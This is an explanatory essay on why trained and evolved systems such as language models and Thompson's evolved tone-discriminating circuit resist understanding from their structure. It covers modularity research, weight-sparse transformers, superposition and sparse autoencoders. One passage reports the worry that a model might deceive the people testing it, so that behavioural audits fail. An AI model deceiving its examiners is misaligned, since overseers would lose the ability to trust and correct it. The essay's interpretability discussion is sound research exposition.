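# Why trained and evolved systems are hard to understand from their structure

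## Designed, trained and evolved systems, and the claim that structure is not enough

In a designed system, such as a bridge, a clock or a payroll program, someone chose each part for a stated purpose. A trained system gets its internal numbers from many small corrections, each meant to improve a score. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained systems. An evolved system comes from copying with random variation, in which only the best performers are copied. Living things are evolved systems, and engineers have bred circuits and programs in the same way.

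An engineer who opens a clock can usually work out what each wheel is for, because a clockmaker put it there to do a job. Training sets the numbers in a language model, and nobody chooses any particular number for a purpose. Many people have concluded that the structure of trained and evolved systems cannot by itself reveal what they do, and that we have to judge them by their behaviour. This is plausible, but the reasons people usually give don't fully support it.

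### Three ways to make a machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, included a small designed system in his essay *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967). It is a program that finds the square root of a number X by a method usually credited to Newton. The program starts with a guess of 1. It divides X by the guess, averages the result with the guess, and uses that average as the new guess. It repeats these steps until the square of the new guess differs from X by no more than 0.001. For X = 9, the program computes new guesses of 5, 3.4, 3.024 and 3.0001, then stops.

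Every step has a purpose. The averaging works because a guess that is too high makes X divided by the guess too low, so the root lies between them. The subtraction measures the remaining error, and the 0.001 sets how much error is acceptable. The listing's last line mistakenly prints the leftover difference instead of the root. Anyone who knows what the program is for can find this mistake by reading that line and fix it by changing one letter.

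A neural network is made differently. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the result, usually after a simple step such as changing negative totals to zero. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, with each layer taking its inputs from earlier ones. They choose this arrangement, but they don't know which weights would work well, so they start with random ones. The network then receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word. A separate algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. For a large language model, this happens trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

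A neuron with a single weight shows the arithmetic of training. Suppose the input is 2 and the output should be 6. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2, which is 4 too low. A common rule adds to the weight a small fraction, here a tenth, of the error times the input: 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. The weight is now 1.8 and the output 3.6. The next correction raises the weight to 2.28, and after twenty rounds it is within a ten-thousandth of 3, a value no programmer entered. This hardly matters with one weight, since anyone can see that a weight of 3 triples the input. But a large model has billions or even trillions of weights, and what any one of them contributes depends on many others.

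A genetic algorithm, the standard way to produce an evolved system on a computer, makes random changes rather than calculated ones as training does. It keeps a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of symbols. It scores every candidate on the task, discards the low scorers, copies the rest with random changes (often splicing two parents together), and repeats this for many generations. In the 1990s, one such run produced a circuit that tells two tones apart. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) had already proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. It compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think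 of a mutation that will cure it. A plain genetic algorithm lacks this advantage because it never traces causes. Training recovers some of it by calculating which way to move each weight, but it doesn't calculate what the weight is for.

Along with the machine, a careful designer leaves a specification that states what counts as correct, a division into parts that a reader can study one at a time, and a reason for each part. Training leaves different records. Sean Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* lists what people know about language models: the prediction task, the method for adjusting the weights, and, where the developer has published them, the final weights and the exact operations that turn an input into a prediction. People do not know how those weights give rise to what the model does.

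The prediction task is also a poor substitute for a specification. Models trained to predict words are sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story knows, though nobody specified any of these as goals. Trott imagines engineers training a contraption of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding to their surprise that it can also drive.

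### "Grown more than they are built"

Turing saw early that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and can get one only with a struggle.

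Minsky described the same loss of understanding in programs that people write by hand. His example is a program for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. A programmer can add advice to the program without knowing much about the part it modifies. If a missionary still gets eaten, the programmer can study the whole program and fix it properly or, more quickly, add another piece of advice to cover the bad case. When a program grows by "partially-understood patches and fixes", Minsky wrote, its programmer begins to "hope instead of know" what it will do.

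Recent versions of the claim describe AI systems as grown. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, reports a favourite saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A video game character speaks a line because a human programmed it in. With a language model, Amodei writes, developers set the conditions for growth, as one does for a plant or a bacterial colony, and the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted", and the chapter's online companion contrasts AIs with "traditional handcrafted software". By September 2026 the metaphor was in common use. In *Behind the Curtain*, by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood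 Research says that developers are "sort of growing" an AI system and cannot design specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software.

Trott has used the metaphor himself and has mixed feelings about it. It quickly conveys that people can create something without understanding it, but only the argument itself explains what they fail to understand and why.

### The argument

Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

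1. Nobody chose the parts of a trained or evolved system, so no record exists of what each part is for.
2. Training and selection keep whatever scores well, and a design that people can read scores no better for it.
3. The result is too large for anyone to read through.
4. So inspecting the structure will not reveal what the system does or will do.
5. So people must judge the system by its behaviour.

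Engineers choose a neural network's layers and the connections between them, but nobody chooses the individual weights, which hold what the network has learned.

The claim that training and evolution are indifferent to legibility is also well supported. Amodei writes that nothing in the way AI models learn or operate is geared towards making them readable by people. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, compares machine learning to biological evolution because both find things that work without the "constraint of 'understandability'" that engineers accept when they build step by step. He suspects that imposing this constraint would make machine learning much less successful. Still, such processes can sometimes produce legible structures. Amodei recalls that researchers studying image-recognition networks found a neuron that responds to cars and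 draws on wheel-detecting neurons for the lower part of the picture. No one had specified this arrangement, but it is close to what an engineer might have designed. Most neurons in language models turned out to be far messier, and researchers still disagree about how much of the mess is in the network and how much comes from the methods used to study it.

Someone who can't understand a large system by reading its structure may still understand it by experimenting on it, and in practice "inspection" means experiment as much as reading. The basic experiment is ablation, which means switching off a part and seeing what changes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers who look for the mechanisms inside networks often infer what a part does by intervening on it and watching the effect on behaviour. They argue that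 a strict opposition between structural and behavioural evidence is misleading at best. If that is right, the first half of the argument applies only to someone who reads the structure and never experiments on it. But an ablation may show little change even when the part was doing something. Quanta Magazine describes networks in which several clusters of components do exactly the same thing, and others in which the remaining components take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off.

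The last step is the weakest. It assumes that we can understand a system from its behaviour when inspecting its structure has failed. A program Turing wrote for the Manchester computer is a counterexample. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The replies revealed almost nothing about the program, but anyone who had the code could work out the next one.

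Amodei raises a different worry, that a model might deceive its examiners. Checking for this by watching how the model acts in front of them is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. AI companies still rely on such tests. VandeHei and Allen say the companies test a model as you would test a person, by giving it a task and watching. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in the same month that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques, perhaps ones that look inside the models. If inspection did fail completely, behaviour would be the only evidence left, but it would not be sufficient just because nothing else was available.

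### Four meanings of "understand"

People who say that nobody understands these systems may mean any of four things, and the argument bears on them unequally.

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict it. Turing's teacher can predict some of a learning machine's behavior without knowing what happens inside it, and anyone with a copy of a program can predict the program perfectly by running the copy, without learning why it behaves as it does.

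Understanding a system can mean being able to explain how its parts produce its behaviour. Explanations can be more or less detailed. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. You may know how the machine works and still not know why it made a particular move.

Understanding a system can mean being able to repair it without breaking something else. Minsky's patching programmer can sometimes do this without a real explanation, and so can AI developers, who change a model's behaviour by training it further. Even a precise repair is limited evidence that someone understands the system. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers sometimes have strong evidence that a network stores a concept in one place, then find that they can alter its knowledge of that concept by changing a different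 part.

It can also mean being able to **guarantee** that the system will never do a certain thing, whatever the input. Newton's program has such a guarantee, because a short proof shows that its guesses converge on the root for any positive X, given exact arithmetic. Minsky remarks that until someone has done this analysis, even those few lines express "a useful but poorly understood idea". Turing doubted that learning could offer such a guarantee, since processes that are learnt "do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result". Amodei says that many financial and safety-critical users avoid AI because nobody can fully set the limits of what it will do.

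The argument therefore casts doubt on explanations of a system and guarantees about it, but little on everyday predictions, which people can make tolerably well from its behaviour as long as new inputs resemble old ones. Whether a system is comprehensible also depends on who is trying to understand it. In the MIT master's thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Ronni Rosenberg (1980) denied that incomprehensibility is a property of a computer system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

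The phrase "black box" is ambiguous in one more way. It can mean a system that people cannot look inside, or one that they can look inside but cannot make sense of. ChatGPT is the first kind for outsiders, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of its main models, though its own staff can presumably look at them. When a company does publish the weights, anyone can read all of them and record the output of every neuron on any prompt. No neuroscientist has ever had that much data from a brain, and yet, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation." Even specialists confuse the two senses. A reviewer once criticised one of Trott's papers on the ground that the workings of such models are already more or less known. That is true of the arithmetic, but Trott was asking which parts of the model do what.

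### Designed software is hard to understand too

One objection is that the contrast with designed systems overstates how well designers understand what they build. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, devoted a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to "Incomprehensible Programs". Bruce Buchanan's 1976 review describes the book as a whole as being about the immorality of giving computers work that only people ought to do. A slide from the University of St Andrews lists the incomprehensibility of large AI programs as a leading reason for Weizenbaum's view.

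Weizenbaum had made the case four years earlier in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (*Science*, 1972). He described giant government and military systems, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam, as patchworks of techniques combined to make them work. Teams built these systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time a system came into use. After that, no single person or small team could understand its inner workings. Its decisions followed rules that nobody knew explicitly, and the rules became "immune to change" because any substantial modification was likely to break the whole system. He thought some compilers and operating systems had already reached that point. He also quoted a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people may eventually understand any machine they make, but perhaps only long after it has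 finished its task.

The objection is right that size is not special to neural networks and that people can fail to understand systems they wrote themselves. Trained systems may even be easier to repair, since developers can retrain a network that nobody understands, while Weizenbaum's operating systems resisted any deep change. But the two kinds of system still differ in whether somebody had a reason for each part. Somebody wrote each line of a patched-together military program to do something, and a patient investigator can hope to recover that purpose from old manuals, the names in the code, or the retired programmer. Nobody chose an individual weight in a trained network for a purpose, so if it has a function, somebody has to discover it, as a biologist does with an organ.

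For Weizenbaum, the important distinction was between patchworks and programs that rested on explicit theories, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, and Dendral, which did chemistry. Programming errors aside, a user who disputes an answer from Mathlab is disputing a particular piece of mathematics, whereas a patchwork has no theory to dispute. The targeting system and the neural network both lack such a theory, although only the targeting system had authors. This distinction leaves more hope of understanding trained systems than the metaphor of growth does, because researchers can supply a missing theory afterwards. Physiologists did so for the heart, which nobody designed. It helped that the heart has chambers and valves, each with a job that one can name, and it is an open question how often selection produces such parts.

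## How selection produces parts without separate functions

Selection can produce systems that don't divide into parts with separate functions as neatly as a heart does. The best-known example is a circuit that tells two tones apart, which Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996).

### Thompson's circuit

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal wiring a computer can change repeatedly. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND, and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner. Eighteen bits per cell determined what the cell computed and where its signals came from, so 1,800 bits specified a complete design.

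The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and zero for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson supplied neither. A cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the parts were about five orders of magnitude too fast for the job, and many people thought the task was impossible.

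The run began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were made from parents chosen by rank, usually by splicing two together, and each new string had an average of 2.7 random bit changes. Thompson had already tried a cruder rule that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, but it failed. He stresses that a scoring rule has to reward very small improvements.

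The best of the first fifty designs put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best design roughly copied its input. By generation 1,100 the output was almost steady for the slow tone and still followed the fast one, but this behaviour had disappeared by generation 1,400. At generation 2,550 the output waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer", as Thompson put it. By generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped, which did not affect the score. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and another thousand generations brought no visible change. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

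Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program froze cells one after another at a constant 0 or 1, and left each one frozen if the score did not drop. This method, called ablation, can miss cells whose individual effects are too small to measure. Some cells in one corner could each be frozen with no measurable difference, but freezing them all did noticeable harm. He had to settle those cases by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

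The circuit turned out to need 32 cells, several of which had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these badly impaired the circuit, even though the cell's computed result was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which a wiring diagram would show.

The circuit was also fitted to the conditions in which it evolved. The chip stayed within five degrees of 31 °C during the run, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. The design also depended, though not very deeply, on the patch of silicon where it evolved. When he loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. But another member of the final population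 scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new corner, and after 100 more generations performance there was perfect again.

### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out most of how the tone circuit operates, though popular retellings tend to leave this out and end with a circuit that nobody can understand. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, had earlier called the analysis of circuits evolved on such chips "difficult or impossible", because measuring equipment cannot reach their internal parts.

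They began by drawing the necessary cells as a logic diagram, temporarily assuming that each cell was a proper logic gate. The diagram contained several loops, where a signal can return to its starting point. But many of the gates on these loops were types such as AND and OR, where one input can fix the output regardless of the others. Whenever the incoming wave is high, these gates break every loop in two of the circuit's three sections, A and B, and both sections settle to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds. Section C, which holds the output steady, does not change during this time either.

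So nothing happens in the circuit while the wave stays high. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the wave's fall, the output takes the correct value for the length of the pulse that just ended. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they measured the chip's power consumption, which dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and built a detector from two of the chip's cells to find pulses too brief to see from outside. It detected none.

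Next they simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither copy could tell the tones apart, so the timing had to depend on something physical that the logic diagram left out. The best clue came from the first ancestor in the run that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor had an identical logic diagram but always oscillated at the slower rate.

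The finished circuit does something similar inside section A. Sections B and C turn roughly the first 100 nanoseconds of A's oscillation into a steady high or low output, and Thompson and Layzell reproduced that part in simulation. They also explained the unconnected cells, which fine-tune the delays on the path that carries A's signals to the other sections. The cells lie on or beside that path, and changing its delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

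Thompson and Layzell never found the physical effect that records the length of the pulse. They ruled out hidden activity in the circuit, self-heating and several other candidates, and guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. Their partial explanation still showed something the half-second tests could not: the circuit is very unlikely to drift into odd behaviour after hours of normal running, because every high half-cycle returns the logic to the same state.

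### Why designers keep parts apart

According to Thompson, no engineer would have drawn such a circuit because designing it on paper would require equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in it, at every stage. Engineers avoid this by breaking a system into parts that they can understand one at a time, restricting how those parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. A logic gate, for example, is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly. It behaves as a clean 0 or 1 only if the designer follows rules, such as letting a signal feed back to its source only on the tick of a clock. These rules make the circuit possible to reason about, but they exclude most of what the chip can physically do. Thompson's scoring rule imposed no such restrictions, so selection kept stray couplings that raised the score.

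The philosopher Daniel Dennett had drawn the same contrast in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994). Human designers worry about side effects they can't foresee, so they give each element one job and insulate it from the rest. Natural selection works without foresight, so it involves no such precautions. Most designs with accidental interactions are terrible, but occasionally an interaction helps, and one element ends up serving several functions. Someone who takes an evolved thing apart assuming that each piece has one purpose will therefore predictably overlook any others.

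An example in Layzell's report suggests that selection can produce parts without separate functions without relying on exotic physics, which a neural network running as software doesn't have. Engineers usually build a loudspeaker crossover as two independent filters, one that sends low notes to the woofer and one that sends high notes to the tweeter. John Koza evolved a crossover in simulation, where components can interact only through their official connections, and it had numerous links between the two halves.

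Systems entangled in this way can still be analyzed. Thompson had also evolved a 4 kHz oscillator in simulation, using gates that switch in about a nanosecond. Analysis showed that its slow rhythm was the beat between two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency.

### Simon's argument that evolution favours separable parts

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon precisely described tidily divided systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system **nearly decomposable** if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. A few days later the whole building is at one temperature. Each room behaves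 almost independently in the short run and affects the others only through its average temperature in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

The mathematical version uses a table whose entry r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. Simon admitted that very few imaginable systems have this property, but he thought it was common in nature.

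Simon explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each make watches of 1,000 parts. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one in a hundred each time a part is added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The figure is nearer 2,000 if one also counts the work in Hora's successful subassemblies. Complex things therefore appear much sooner when they form through stable intermediate stages, and Simon concluded that hierarchies are the complex forms that have "the time to evolve".

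The argument is mainly about how a complex thing first forms, and less about what happens to its parts afterwards, as the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt objected in *Complexity and Organization* (1974). Once subsystems are bound together in a larger whole, selection acts on the whole, and the subsystems can adapt to one another until they no longer work separately.

Wimsatt also pointed out that an organism can be divided into parts in several ways, such as by anatomy, by cell type or by chemical reaction, and that the boundaries often don't line up, whereas in a lump of granite they mostly do. He called a system interactionally complex to the extent that parts under one division affect parts under another, so that nobody can predict its behaviour from one division alone. Thompson's unconnected cells fit this description because they are outside the working circuit on a map of the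 wiring but inside it on a map of physical proximity.

Simon recognized that his evidence might be biased. He wrote that any important systems that are complex but not hierarchic "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

### When selection does produce modules

Computer simulations support Wimsatt's objection, but only when the goal stays fixed. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, from Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute, reports that selection towards a constant goal usually leads to networks without modules. Even a network that starts out modular soon acquires connections that raise its score and make its modules less distinct.

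Evolution can produce separate modules when the goal keeps changing but its subproblems stay the same. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, switching the goal back and forth between (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) and (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W), where XOR means "one or the other but not both". The circuits evolved a separate module for each XOR subproblem, and when the goal switched, a few mutations rewired the connection between the modules. Kashtan and Alon suggested that the switching moves a population towards designs that are close to good solutions for both goals, and that these designs seem to be the modular ones. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model simple enough to solve mathematically, which helps explain both why modules evolve and why evolution is much faster under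 changing goals than under a fixed one.

Bacteria in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria in stable ones, which is some evidence from nature that changing goals favor modularity. But a changing goal is not sufficient. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) reports a model of hosts and parasites in which modularity did not evolve at any setting, even though the target alternated, in whole or in half. According to *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), modules can also arise without a changing goal when one set of genes has to produce new patterns of activity while preserving the old ones, as happens in a developing animal.

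In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found a simpler cause of modularity, which was selection for fewer connections. They evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. Selecting for both performance and fewer connections produced modular networks, while selecting for performance alone mostly did not. A follow-up by Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, reported that selecting for fewer connections also produced a hierarchy of modules, and that the resulting networks performed better and adapted faster to new environments. Without that selection, no hierarchy evolved, even when the task was hierarchical.

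So selection can produce separable parts under particular pressures. One such pressure is a penalty on connections, which developers can impose on a neural network.

### Training networks to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They hoped to discourage superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

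The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and, for each one, searched for the smallest circuit, or subset of the model's parts, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" networks that predicted text equally well. The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about one researcher-day each.

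One circuit closes a quotation in Python code, where the closing mark must match the opening one. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. One channel detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second forward, which determines the closing mark. The model still did the task when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average value, but it did badly when only the circuit's own parts were frozen.

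Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Because the average shrinks as the text gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model close too few brackets. The prediction was correct, which is strong evidence for their explanation. Long nested lists also caused the same error in dense networks of similar ability.

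Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model easier to read but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes the same limit and the same heavy demand for computing power. In contrast, the networks evolved with a penalty on connections performed better than those without one, perhaps because their tasks divided neatly into parts, which may not be true of predicting text.

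The small circuits may also make the method look more successful than it is. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result and then tested whether such circuits match what the full model does. In one task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences in which the two names differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by picking the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still got 81 per cent right, but many of the extracted circuits got almost none right. The search even found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task in which the correct completion was "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Drori attributes these problems to the search method, not to sparse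 training itself, and concedes that setting the removed parts to zero, instead of to average values as Gao and colleagues did, may have made them worse.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search. They removed single weights, recorded which words the model then predicted differently, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight mattered. For example, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from". A rule counted only if it still held on new text. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model had rules that passed this test, as did about 10 per cent in Drori's sparse model, 1.5 per cent in its dense counterpart and 0.4 per cent in another small dense model. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also cannot express conditions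 that depend on meaning or on long stretches of text, so the true share may be higher.

An approach that takes less compute limits how many neurons can be active at once without restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could identify the texts that activate it with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for an equally capable dense network and 50 per cent for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to maintain performance. It is unknown whether this trade-off holds for models trained on more than children's stories.

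None of this directly explains the dense models already in use. Gao and colleagues took a first step by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with mathematical "bridges" to translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. Another option is to train a finished model further so that it uses fewer connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this to the attention connections of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and found that the important components before and after only partly overlapped. The extra training had moved some of the computation onto new pathways, so an explanation of the sparser model only partly explains the original.

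## Whether trained networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models partly because they suspected that ordinary networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Much of the field had believed this for years. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for this, some of which he had gathered himself. Other researchers published tests and objections over the next few weeks, and the matter is not settled. If Cammarata is right, trained networks are hard to understand for a different reason than most specialists thought.

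Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This makes the network harder to interpret, because the neuron's activity alone doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

### Three features in two neurons

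The leading explanation has been superposition, the overlapping of features that Gao and colleagues hoped to discourage. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. In superposition, each feature corresponds to a particular pattern of activity across many neurons, called a direction, rather than to a neuron of its own.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Their activity is a pair of numbers, which one can draw as a point on a plane. Suppose the network has to represent three features, and gives each an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

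- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.5, 0.87)
- c = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network checks for a feature by multiplying each number in the current activity by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the results. This sum, called the dot product, is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for an arrow with either of the others.

If only feature a is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero, as many neurons do, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If a and b are both present, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after the same step are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Each of the two features now reads half its true strength, so a neuron that receives only the reading for a responds the same way to a at full strength alongside b as to a at half strength alone. If all three features are present, the arrows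 cancel and every reading is zero.

These errors do little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. If each of the three is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs, about 3 per cent of inputs contain at least one. In 99 per cent of those, only one is present and the network reads it without error. But if each is present in half of all inputs, two or more occur together half the time and the scheme is useless. Most features of text are sparse. Most passages, for example, are not in French and do not mention cars.

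Larger networks can mix many more concepts in the same neurons. If directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a network with only 30 neurons 400 features to represent.

In the two-neuron example, the first neuron is polysemantic because its activity is 1 when a is present and −0.5 when either b or c is. Turning all three arrows by the same angle would leave the dot products between them unchanged, and the scheme would work just as well, but each neuron would combine the features in different proportions. So if networks work this way, which features share a neuron is arbitrary, and studying neurons one at a time will reveal little. Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that researchers would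 have to untie before they could study anything.

### Untying the knot with a second network

The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It converts the activity of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original activity from that list. Researchers hope that each number will correspond to one feature, which they can name by looking at the texts that make the number large.

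If x is the original activity, the list is f = g(Wx + b), where g sets negative values to zero. The reconstruction is Df. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise ‖x − Df‖² + λΣf<sub>i</sub>. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity in the list. Raising λ gives a sparser list and a worse reconstruction.

For the two-neuron network, a natural sparse autoencoder would use the three arrows for both steps. Given (1, 0), it would produce the list 1, 0, 0 and rebuild the activity exactly. Given a and b together, it would produce 0.5, 0.5, 0 and rebuild an arrow that points in the right direction but is half the correct length.

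Such errors have been a serious problem in practice. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that the learned features can also be polysemantic, because one feature can split into several or absorb part of another.

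In the blog post *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford University discusses the complaint that training sparse autoencoders is more art than science. He also discusses the finding that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting concepts in a model and steering its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders can even find plausible-looking features in networks with random weights. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that by December 2025 their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower practical problems.

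Researchers put up with these drawbacks because individual neurons seemed almost impossible to interpret. In Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, a human rater scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. The same year, OpenAI published a project, started there by Cammarata, that used a language model to write explanations of neurons automatically. About 1.7 per cent of the neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure.

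### Cammarata's case against the old examples

Cammarata, who now works at the AI interpretability startup Goodfire, calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis". Much of it is about InceptionV1, the source of the best-known illustrations of the idea that trained networks use superposition.

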